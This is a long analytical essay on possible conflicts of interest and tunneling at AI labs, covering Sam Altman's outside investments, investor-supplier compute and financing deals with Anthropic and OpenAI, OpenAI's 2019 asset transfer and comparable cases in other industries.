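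Longport also reports that Altman approached SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, about Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. One of SoftBank's funds now backs Helion. This resembles the indirect tunneling that Bebchuk and Hamdani describe, because OpenAI would not have been a party to any deal between SoftBank and Helion. OpenAI would have lost only if it had given SoftBank better terms in return for SoftBank's support of Helion, and nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

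### Reddit

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for content to use in ChatGPT and other products. GeekWire puts the deal at $200 million. According to the Journal's 2024 article, Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of Reddit at the time, which made him its third-largest outside shareholder.

Altman took part in these negotiations, and Molo told him in court that he had an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he had the most context. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he said. He added that others had been in the room and called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

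This is a loose use of the word, since Altman withdrew from approving the deal but not from negotiating it. If his account is right, the board at least knew of the conflict and kept the final decision. But directors who see only the finished terms cannot easily tell whether a different negotiator would have obtained better ones.

The size of the fee probably mattered less to Altman than the announcement. If OpenAI had overpaid by $20 million, a 7.6% owner's share would have been about $1.5 million. His holdings were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year, so a 10% rise in Reddit's share price would have brought him at least $60 million. A review of the fee alone would have overlooked most of what he stood to gain, though this does not mean that he let either sum influence him.

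### Cerebras

OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras is much larger than the Reddit deal, but Altman's stake in Cerebras is only $3.2 million. Even if that stake had risen tenfold, he would have gained less than 1% of what the reported Helion proposal offered.

Published figures for the contract range from $1 billion to $20 billion, partly because they measure different things. *$1 Billion OpenAI Deal Puts Cerebras Systems* (Prior, 2026) describes a commitment to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. The $1 billion in its title probably refers to a secured loan of that amount from OpenAI to Cerebras, reported in *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) by Huxiu, a Chinese business site. Huxiu puts the computing contract itself at more than $10 billion, and Reuters gives $10 billion. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners who criticize the company, gives $20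 billion and dates the signing to about two months after OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

The $10 billion and $20 billion figures are compatible if the first was an early or minimum estimate. EconoTimes' *Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026) reports that Cerebras has $25 billion to $26 billion of contracted work. A $20 billion contract would account for most of that, so $20 billion is probably the better estimate of OpenAI's commitment, although the total does not prove it.

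Molo questioned Altman about the Cerebras deal, but Reuters does not report who proposed, negotiated or approved it for OpenAI. Even if Altman recused himself, that might not have been enough. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its directors, Adam D'Angelo, as holders of Cerebras equity too, but does not give the size of their stakes.

OpenAI negotiated a share of any increase in the value of the chipmaker Cerebras. Huxiu reports that OpenAI received, at almost no cost, warrants for about 12% of the company, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras's market value peaked at $60 billion after it listed its shares in May 2026, when a 12% stake would have been worth roughly $7 billion. The warrants are a sensible response to the problem of gains through valuation, because they let OpenAI profit when its own contract raises Cerebras's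 value. They don't establish that OpenAI paid a fair price for the computing, since a supplier can recover the cost of warrants by charging more.

### Other leaders and the OpenAI Startup Fund

Brockman has financial ties to Altman, which matters because he would be an obvious person to handle a deal from which Altman had withdrawn. According to the House committee's letter, Brockman owns stakes in two startups that Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Mathur names both men as backers of Helion. None of the reports of Altman's testimony suggests that Brockman negotiated with Helion for OpenAI, but he would not have been a disinterested party if he had.

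Brockman also has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's money. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* reports that he owns nearly $30 billion of OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion. That is about 3.5% of the company, so an overpayment of $1 billion would cost him about $35 million. He could still come out ahead if he owned a larger share of the company that received the overpayment.

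Taylor is also the chief executive of Sierra, a smaller AI company. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", but it does not identify any payment or partnership term that favors Sierra. A close association with OpenAI could still make Sierra more attractive to customers and investors, and Taylor could gain from that without OpenAI paying Sierra anything.

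GeekWire reports that in the summer of 2025 Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had invested, about working with OpenAI on data centers in space. The Journal first reported this approach too.

The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, presented a different problem because Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned it until early 2024, when control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI said that the arrangement had always been temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. If so, he had control rights without cash-flow rights. This structure would in principle have let him use the fund to support companies in which he had invested separately, though that does not show that he did.

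Fortune (2023) found that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested in OpenAI, in its venture fund and in Hydrazine, Altman's own venture capital firm. An investor who wants access to a lab may see a reason to put money into its chief executive's fund, even if the executive never asks for it. The university said it had "a longstanding relationship with Sam and Hydrazine IV", which is a more ordinary explanation.

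### The replies from Altman and OpenAI

Altman denies that he used OpenAI to enrich himself. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He told jurors that he had given $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it began, and that he later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that". He defends the individual deals by saying that he recused himself from key discussions or left final approval to the board.

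OpenAI argued that Musk had supported creating a for-profit business, had wanted to control it himself and was suing mainly to weaken a competitor. A jury rejected his claim, but these arguments concern his conduct and motives, not the terms of the deals. The more relevant part of OpenAI's response is that, after Altman's return in 2023, its board set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers. The House letter notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details, so it is hard to tell whether the committee compared Helion with other energy suppliers, for example, or only confirmed that Altman did not vote.

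### How investors reacted to similar deals in Hong Kong

While OpenAI is private, it has no daily share price to show how investors judge its deals with insiders' companies. In *Tunneling, propping, and expropriation*, Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006) used the share prices of companies listed in Hong Kong to study their deals with controlling shareholders, which are known there as connected transactions. They measured each company's excess return, the part of the change in its share price that general market movements do not explain.

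On average, companies that announced connected transactions had significantly negative excess returns, and they did significantly worse than companies that announced similar deals with unconnected parties. This comparison is useful because investors may dislike certain kinds of deal, such as large acquisitions, whoever the other party is. The additional fall suggests that investors expected the insiders to benefit at the company's expense, though they may have been wrong about particular deals.

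Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis found only limited evidence that the companies' shares had traded at a discount before the announcements, so investors apparently lowered their valuations only once a deal had occurred. However, *Does the market understand the ex ante risk of expropriation* (Cheung, Rau and colleagues, 2021) found that the market discounted some kinds of assets in advance but not others, such as inventories and fixed assets. Investors may therefore foresee part of the risk.

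Some deals with insiders help the company. *Tunneling and propping up* (Cheung, Jing and colleagues, 2009) examined transactions between Chinese listed companies and their controlling shareholders in 2001 and 2002. It found that minority shareholders sometimes gained from a controller's support, though tunneling seemed more common overall.

These results justify suspicion of deals like OpenAI's, but they come from companies with controlling shareholders, and Altman does not control OpenAI through shares. The method also measures only the effect on the company that announces the deal. If a contract with OpenAI greatly increased Helion's value and cost OpenAI nothing, such a study would find no harm, even though Altman would have made a lot of money.

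### Whether Anthropic has similar deals

Published accounts of Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares describe no comparable deal between Anthropic and a company owned by one of its leaders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the 33 exhibits filed with the application, which include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, along with office leases, a credit agreement, a chip lease and contracts on pay. It identifies none of these as a deal with an executive's own company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the application, and none concerns such a deal.

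This is weak evidence that no such contracts exist. Companies file only their more important contracts as exhibits, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial ones. A summary of the ten most striking points could also easily omit a small contract with a director's company.

Anthropic's directors have outside interests that could lead to conflicts. A chart of its leadership by Palazzolo for The Information includes Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Anthropic has announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the board. Confluent could sell software to Anthropic, and Novartis could buy AI services from it. Such contracts could be fair even if they were related-party transactions.

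The difference between the two labs may also partly reflect how much outsiders know about each one. The list of Altman's holdings became public because Musk sued and his lawyers could demand documents. Anthropic's leaders have not had their private investments examined in court in the same way.

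## Computing and licence deals with investors who are also suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and charge a fee for offering its models to their cloud customers. Microsoft has similar roles at OpenAI. These contracts are far larger than most contracts with companies Sam Altman has invested in. Anthropic has promised to pay the three companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

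An ordinary shareholder gets money out of a company only after the company has paid its costs. An investor who is also a supplier receives some of those costs as income. If the company overpays the supplier, the supplier gains at the expense of the other owners, which at OpenAI include the charity.

### Ways to get paid ahead of other owners

The simplest way for an investor that is also a supplier to extract value from a lab is to raise the price of computing. Suppose an investor owns 27% of a lab, as Microsoft did of OpenAI Group after the recapitalization, and overcharges it by $1 billion. The investor receives $1 billion as a supplier and loses $270 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of $730 million. A charity with a 26% stake loses $260 million, and the remaining owners lose $470 million.

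A contract can also set a minimum purchase, which the lab must pay for even if it loses its customers. The unit price may be fair, but the lab has taken on a risk that the supplier would otherwise bear and should get a discount or something else in return. If the supplier also lends the lab money, the lab must pay interest on the loan before shareholders receive anything.

A revenue share also comes before profit, because it depends only on sales. An investor entitled to 20% of a lab's revenue would collect $6 billion on sales of $30 billion even if the lab lost money that year. An investor may instead take a license to the lab's technology, which is especially hard to value because the benefit appears in the investor's own products and the lab may record no expense.

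A lab has to buy computing from someone, so these payments are tunneling only to the extent that the investor gets more than an unconnected supplier would. Tax authorities face a similar problem when two parts of a multinational company trade. They check the price, called a "transfer price", because the company can use it to move profit to a country with lower taxes.

### How money moves between Amazon and Anthropic

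In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of nonvoting preferred shares in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can draw the additional money in $5 billion steps as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The additional money is therefore tied to the capacity that Amazon sells to Anthropic.

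Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or, with some exceptions, pay the shortfall. It can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to remedy the breach. Amazon may put in $20 billion under this agreement and receive at least $110 billion over ten years, though most of that could go to chips, buildings and electricity rather than profit.

Amazon also earns money when Anthropic sells its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion, so each percentage point in the marketplaces' fees would have cost Anthropic about $78 million in those six months.

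Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to subtract them from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This lets Amazon recover part of the loans by withholding its own payments, whereas an ordinary lender has to wait for the borrower to pay.

These loans have not turned into shares because Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company, although Amazon can waive the limit. Amazon still has a large financial interest in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings in *Adding it Up* and found that Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion and its preferred shares at $92.5 billion on September 30. The notes are worth far more than Amazon lent because they can convert into shares.

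### Google and Broadcom

Google and Broadcom have also combined supply and finance, on different terms.

| Company | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the company provides in financing | Limit on its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | $10.0 billion of shares bought; up to $20 billion more | 14.99% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | $5.0 billion of shares bought in April 2026; up to $15 billion more; $6.2 billion in older loans | 12% |
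| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Up to $42 billion in notes, usable only for rent | Not reported |

Google's additional money is available until December 2030 and depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the funding. Rijo puts the total at $30 billion, which probably includes the $10.0 billion Google has already invested. Anthropic told investors that it has exceeded the targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the additional money by June 30.

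The revenue targets raise a concern about the mission more than about price. If Anthropic held back a product for safety reasons, its revenue might fall, and it could lose access to Google's money just when it needed the funds. Many lenders impose conditions like this for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic has blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how far its revenue could fall before it missed them.

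Broadcom, which turns Google's chip designs into hardware, leases equipment to Anthropic. Under a contract that took effect on March 31, 2026, Broadcom will accept notes, a form of debt, in place of part of the rent. Anthropic cannot draw the financing as cash. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years, and at 13% to about $1.90 billion.

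Interest would add to any overcharge in the rent. If Broadcom charged $100 million too much and Anthropic paid with a 9% note, the extra debt would grow to $156 million after five years. The structure permits this, but nobody has shown that the rent is too high.

The notes may also convert into Anthropic shares, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from October 1, 2026. The report put the lease commitment at $125.2 billion, but later accounts of the registration statement put it at $161.2 billion. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. It also warned that some defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and restrict its use of the notes.

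Broadcom can also receive its money at the start. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders usually have reason to check what a borrower pays for equipment, because they may have to sell it if the borrower defaults. But Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) explains that Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior debt. The senior lenders therefore have less reason to worry about an inflated price. Blackstone has more reason to worry, because it is providing junior debt beyond that amount.

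Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a similar arrangement, in which a company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Google sold the chips and also owns part of Anthropic, which rents them.

### Microsoft's return from OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had paid $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by June 30, 2026. In the twelve months to that date, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of the period. In the next quarter, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, or about 11% of its total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or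 Xbox*.

The $24.1 billion includes both OpenAI's revenue-share payments and its purchases of services, and analysts do not know how much came from each. Microsoft has to spend money on data centers to provide cloud services, while collecting a revenue share costs it almost nothing. Microsoft's profit could therefore be modest if most of the money paid for computing, but if a large part was revenue share, Microsoft may have recovered much of its investment in a single year while keeping all its shares.

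Microsoft and OpenAI have changed the terms repeatedly. In October 2025 they announced that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032. The licence would also cover models built after AGI, unlike the rights investors received in 2019. The revenue share was to continue until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

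In April 2026 the companies announced that the license would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. They also agreed that OpenAI would pay the revenue share until 2030, up to an overall cap, regardless of its technical progress. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported the loss of exclusivity in July and described it as another revision, so the companies may have adjusted the terms again.

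The April changes benefited OpenAI by letting it offer its models through Microsoft's competitors. A cap also limits what Microsoft can take from OpenAI's sales ahead of the OpenAI Foundation and other owners. But the cap does not limit what Microsoft can earn by selling computing to OpenAI, so someone still needs to check those prices.

### The related-party figures in OpenAI's draft filing

In June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported on financial statements connected with OpenAI's confidential application to sell shares. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, the statements showed no debt on March 31 but about $665 billion of purchase commitments off the balance sheet. Most of these commitments are for computing, from suppliers including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon.

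Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) cites further figures from The Information for the first quarter of 2026. Related parties received about 45% of OpenAI's spending and 72% of its cost of revenue, which mainly covers the computing needed to run its models. OpenAI earned $758 million from related parties, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and paid for some computing with $488 million of its own shares.

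These numbers fall well short of supporting Wallstreetcn's conclusion that OpenAI has become Altman's "personal cash machine". A company's accounts can treat a large shareholder as a related party, and the article itself names Microsoft as an investor that OpenAI pays for computing. The figures do not show how much went to companies that Altman partly owns, or whether OpenAI paid more than it would have paid anyone else.

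Related-party deals account for much of OpenAI's business. If related parties' 72% share of OpenAI's cost of revenue held for a full year in which that cost was $20 billion, an average overcharge of 5% of the amount paid would transfer $720 million to them.

When a lab pays a supplier in shares, the price of the shares needs checking as well as the price of the computing. If OpenAI issued the $488 million of shares at 10% below their fair value, the supplier would have received shares worth about $542 million, $54 million more than the bill. The Foundation and the other existing owners would have borne that cost through dilution, even if the computing was fairly priced.

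OpenAI also receives revenue from related parties. An investor that buys more of OpenAI's services than it needs would support the lab, at least for a time, and could make the lab's sales look stronger to other investors. But a technology company may simply want to use the models, and a twelvefold increase in this revenue is less surprising if the earlier amount was small.

### How nursing homes hid profits in rent and fees

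The labs' accounts cannot show how much of a supplier's bill is hidden profit, but researchers have estimated this in another industry. In *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, Gandhi and Olenski (2024) studied Illinois nursing homes, many of which rented their buildings or bought management services from companies their owners also owned.

The transfer alone does not enrich someone who owns both companies, but a home that appears unprofitable has a stronger case for higher government payments. An injured resident who sues the home may also find it harder to collect money that another company holds.

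Gandhi and Olenski measured how a nursing home's payments changed when it began dealing with a related company, and compared this with the change at homes that had not switched. Suppose a home's annual rent rises from $500,000 to $800,000 after its owner moves the building into his own property company. If rents at the other homes rise by $50,000 over the same period, the method attributes the remaining $250,000 to the switch. This is better than comparing rent levels, because a home in an expensive neighborhood might pay more whoever owned the building.

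They found that rents and management fees rose when homes began buying from related companies. They then applied the estimated markups to all the related-party deals in their data and concluded that the homes had hidden 63% of their actual profits in 2019.

The estimate holds only if the homes that switched are representative of the rest. It would also be too high if owners tended to renovate a building, or improve its management, when they moved it to a related company. Still, it's strong evidence that ordinary-looking rents and fees can conceal most of an organization's profit.

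Computing contracts could hide profits in the same way, because a lab's accounts would record an inflated bill as a cost. But the 63% figure for nursing homes should not be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the homes' owners controlled both parties to each deal, while Microsoft and Amazon have to negotiate with a lab they do not control. Each company also holds shares in the lab it supplies, which gives it some reason to want the lab to succeed.

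The method would also be hard to apply to AI labs. Gandhi and Olenski could observe many homes before and after a switch, but there are only a few leading labs, and their largest suppliers have often been their investors from an early stage. Chip prices and performance change much faster than building values, so a lab's earlier bills would be a poor guide to what it should pay now.

### Why the terms may be fair

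None of Anthropic's investor-suppliers can simply impose a contract on it. The holders of its nonvoting Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's registration statement. At OpenAI, Microsoft's large stake does not let it choose the directors. A supplier could still influence a lab that depended on its chips, whether or not the supplier owned shares.

The suppliers compete with each other too. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages the capacity as a single pool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If it can move work from one kind of chip to another, it can refuse a bad offer. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

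Anthropic does not seem desperate for money. Mowshowitz calculated in October 2026 that it had $131 billion on hand, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. It was in a weaker position when it signed some of the contracts, and money cannot immediately increase the supply of chips. Still, a lab with this much money has less need to accept expensive computing in exchange for investment.

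A high price may also reflect scarcity. Anthropic (2026) attributed its April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom to demand and reported that its annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. A company growing that fast might reasonably pay a high price for computing capacity it can use soon.

Amazon would also lose if it seriously harmed Anthropic. It valued its Anthropic notes and preferred shares at $238.7 billion, about 12% of the $2 trillion valuation that KSL reported as possible for Anthropic's listing. If 5% of Amazon's $110 billion contract were an overcharge, Amazon would collect an extra $5.5 billion over ten years and lose about $0.7 billion as an investor, for a net gain of $4.8 billion. But if the higher costs slowed Anthropic's growth enough to lower its value by another 2%, Amazon would lose nearly all of that gain. Amazon's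 stake therefore protects Anthropic better against a crippling price than against a moderately inflated one.

Competition may also be weaker than one would expect from the number of suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom helps make Google's chips, which Anthropic uses, and also has a custom chip program with OpenAI. Amazon has invested in both labs. These companies compete for many contracts, but the same few are repeatedly involved as suppliers and investors.

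The public evidence shows serious conflicts of interest but does not show tunneling. Competition makes extreme overpricing unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against overpricing of a few percent.

### Checking the price

The usual way to test a transfer price is to compare it with what unconnected companies paid for the same thing. The terms are rarely identical, so whoever runs the test has to adjust for the differences.

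For example, suppose an investor charges a lab $2.60 an hour for a chip, 4% more than the $2.50 that independent customers pay. Suppose also that the lab buys far more than those customers, which normally earns a 15% discount, and commits for several years, which earns a further 10%. The comparable price is then about $1.91, so the lab is overpaying by 36%. Adjustments can also favor the supplier, since newer chips, faster delivery or greater reliability might justify a price well above $2.50.

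The test has to cover investment terms as well as computing. An investor might charge too much for chips but offset this by paying a generous price for the lab's shares or lending to it cheaply, so looking only at the chips would exaggerate the lab's loss. Conversely, a supplier could charge a fair price for chips but receive shares too cheaply.

Valuing the investment is difficult even for the companies involved. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic valued Amazon's notes at $130.5 billion on the same day that Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. The companies can have legitimate reasons for using different methods, but the $15.7 billion gap is larger than the average of about $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon. The choice of valuation could therefore decide whether the whole package looks fair.

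One contract that might serve as a comparison is Anthropic's deal to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which Zinner describes as a supplier but not as a source of finance. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has no such right under its minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These investors may have charged less in return for a longer commitment, or obtained better terms for themselves. Comparing the price per unit of computing would help to show which.

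Outsiders do not have that price. According to Rijo, Anthropic has blacked out the cost of each group of chips, the amount of capacity that triggers Amazon's funding, and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. American securities rules let a company withhold confidential terms that it considers immaterial. Withholding them also makes commercial sense, because a supplier that knew its competitors' prices could use them in its next negotiation with Anthropic.

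The published totals don't show whether $110 billion was a fair price, because that depends on how much computing it bought. Even an outsider who knew the quantity would need the conversion prices to tell whether Amazon had made up for a discount on computing by getting shares for too little.

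## Moving technology and staff out of the mission-bound entity

Asset tunneling can cost a lab more than an overpriced supply contract would, because a single transaction can take away all future earnings from the lab's technology.

### How the transfer works

Suppose a charity spends $40 million of donations developing an AI model, and its directors then sell the model for the same amount to a company they partly own. The model then earns the company $30 million a year for ten years. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return could have paid about $184 million for that income, so the charity has lost about $144 million.

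The charity's accounts would show no loss from the sale and might show a gain. Accountants generally record research costs as an expense in the year they arise, so the model would have appeared on the balance sheet at little or no value before the sale.

An AI lab's main assets are its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, data, name, researchers and business opportunities. Weights and code are easy to copy, so a lab can give them to another company and still have them, but it loses the advantage of being the only one that does.

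Researchers' future work usually belongs to whoever employs them, so moving staff to another entity also moves the models they have yet to build. A lab can lose a business opportunity even less visibly, for example when an executive starts a private company to sell a product that the lab could have sold. The Peronnet family did something similar with its warehouse.

A charity can protect itself against a low price by taking shares as well as cash. If the charity in the example had received 80% of the company, it would have kept most of the gain however badly its directors had valued the model. A small or capped stake would protect it less.

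### OpenAI's 2019 transfer

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". It also had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with businesses, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Three years later, it moved technology and staff into its new capped-profit company. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the changes on its tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

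The nonprofit was small after the transfer. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 reports 11 employees. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, worked ten hours a week for the nonprofit and thirty for related organizations, according to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data. But the return lists GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced that year, among the nonprofit's own accomplishments, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P."

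The balance sheet in the same return shows $21.4 million of total assets and no intangible assets. The nonprofit might have recorded its own research at zero anyway, so the lack of intangible assets doesn't prove that it gave the technology away for nothing. Total assets fell from $31.0 million a year earlier, but the nonprofit gave away about $10.3 million in grants during 2020, so the fall isn't evidence of stripping. The balance sheet doesn't show what the nonprofit received in exchange for the technology. Any value recorded for its stake in the company must be within "other assets", which came to less than $1 million. In 2024 the nonprofit still reported total assets of only $14.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

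In a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said that the nonprofit had transferred "certain assets" and received a capped equity stake equal to their fair market value, which the board had based on an independent valuation. The nonprofit held this stake in addition to its right to any profit above the caps. According to the 2020 return, any contract between the nonprofit and the company had to be on arm's-length terms or terms more favorable to the nonprofit.

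Critics say the same events emptied a charity. According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk's lawyers argued during his lawsuit that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit like a "shell" after 2019, moving employees and intellectual property out of it. One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. In the petition that prompted OpenAI's letter, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations made the related argument that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets.

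OpenAI replied that it had never diverted those assets, because the nonprofit had exchanged them for fair value and still held what it received. It also argued that giving employees a financial interest served the mission, since it could not otherwise have hired the people it needed.

The jury rejected Musk's claim because it found that he had sued too late, and it made no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Molo said he planned to appeal.

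Some insiders clearly gained, such as Greg Brockman, who acquired a stake worth nearly $30 billion. He could not have done so in a nonprofit, which has no shares. Whether the charity lost depends on what its technology and staff were worth in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The company's later success is poor evidence of that value, because the company needed billions of dollars of outside money and could easily have failed.

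The independent valuation would be much better evidence, but in its letter OpenAI gives neither the amount nor the size of the capped stake. It also doesn't say whether the appraisers counted the research team and the OpenAI name, or only the existing code and equipment. The terms of Microsoft's investment later in 2019 might offer a check, since Microsoft was bargaining for itself. Without these figures, the claims that the charity received fair value and that insiders underpaid it are both plausible but unproven.

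The effects of the transfer grew as the company's staff built new models. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported in 2024 that the for-profit company held the intellectual property to OpenAI's models, and that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Transformer that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" its arrangements to protect the nonprofit's control. That control matters because the nonprofit could still direct how the company used technology the nonprofit no longer owned. The interests the charity could exchange in 2025 depended on what it had accepted in 2019, though the price of that exchange is a separate question.

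### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A buyer can get much of a lab's value without acquiring the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the public benefit corporation Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for a nonexclusive license to its models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

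Inflection reportedly used the money to pay its investors 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had invested. The employees got jobs at Microsoft, on terms that are mostly private. Inflection kept its name, its models and the right to license them to others, but lost most of the people who could improve them. Under a new chief executive, it shifted from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

The third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board, and his venture capital firm had invested in Inflection, so he had interests on both sides of the deal. Investors had valued Inflection at about $4 billion in 2023, so $650 million looks low. But Inflection was competing with far richer companies, and its investors may have preferred a small profit to a likely loss.

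Such deals create an opportunity for tunneling because the buyer pays the lab and its leaders separately. Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $1 billion, and a fair division would be $800 million for the license and $200 million for the staff. The lab's founders could accept a $500 million license fee in return for $500 million in pay and shares for themselves and their colleagues. The buyer spends the same amount, but the lab's owners lose $300 million. Nobody has shown that this happened at Inflection.

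Inflection's investors received a payment, but nobody received anything on behalf of the public benefit named in the company's charter. Britain's competition regulator reviewed the hiring and the license together as a merger and cleared the deal in September 2024, but its task was to protect competition, not Inflection's public purpose.

A similar deal could get around some of the OpenAI Foundation's protections. According to OpenAI's letter, the Foundation has consent rights over "any sale or other change-of-control transactions". A nonexclusive license combined with mass resignations might not count as either. The Foundation could replace directors who approved a bad license, but it could not make researchers stay. Agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor are generally unenforceable in California.

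OpenAI came close to losing its staff in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman and Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed. Nearly all OpenAI employees supported his return. The petitioners attributed this support to the employees' financial stakes, which OpenAI called an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". Whatever the employees' motives, a charity whose main asset is its staff is in a weak position to negotiate with its leaders, because the staff can resign.

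### Health Net

The record is clearer for California's health plans, because the charities' assets eventually had a market price. Many health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through chosen doctors and hospitals for a flat fee, began as nonprofits, and some received government grants reserved for nonprofits. From the 1980s, many converted to for-profit companies. California law required a converting HMO to give its fair market value to a charity, so insiders who wanted to buy cheaply needed a low valuation.

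In 1991, 32 managers of Health Net, California's second-largest HMO, proposed to take it over and valued it at $108 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* reports that Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the valuation was only about two and a half years' profit. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, said that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had derived the figure independently. He also argued that Health Net needed investors because it had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988 and had no way to replace the money.

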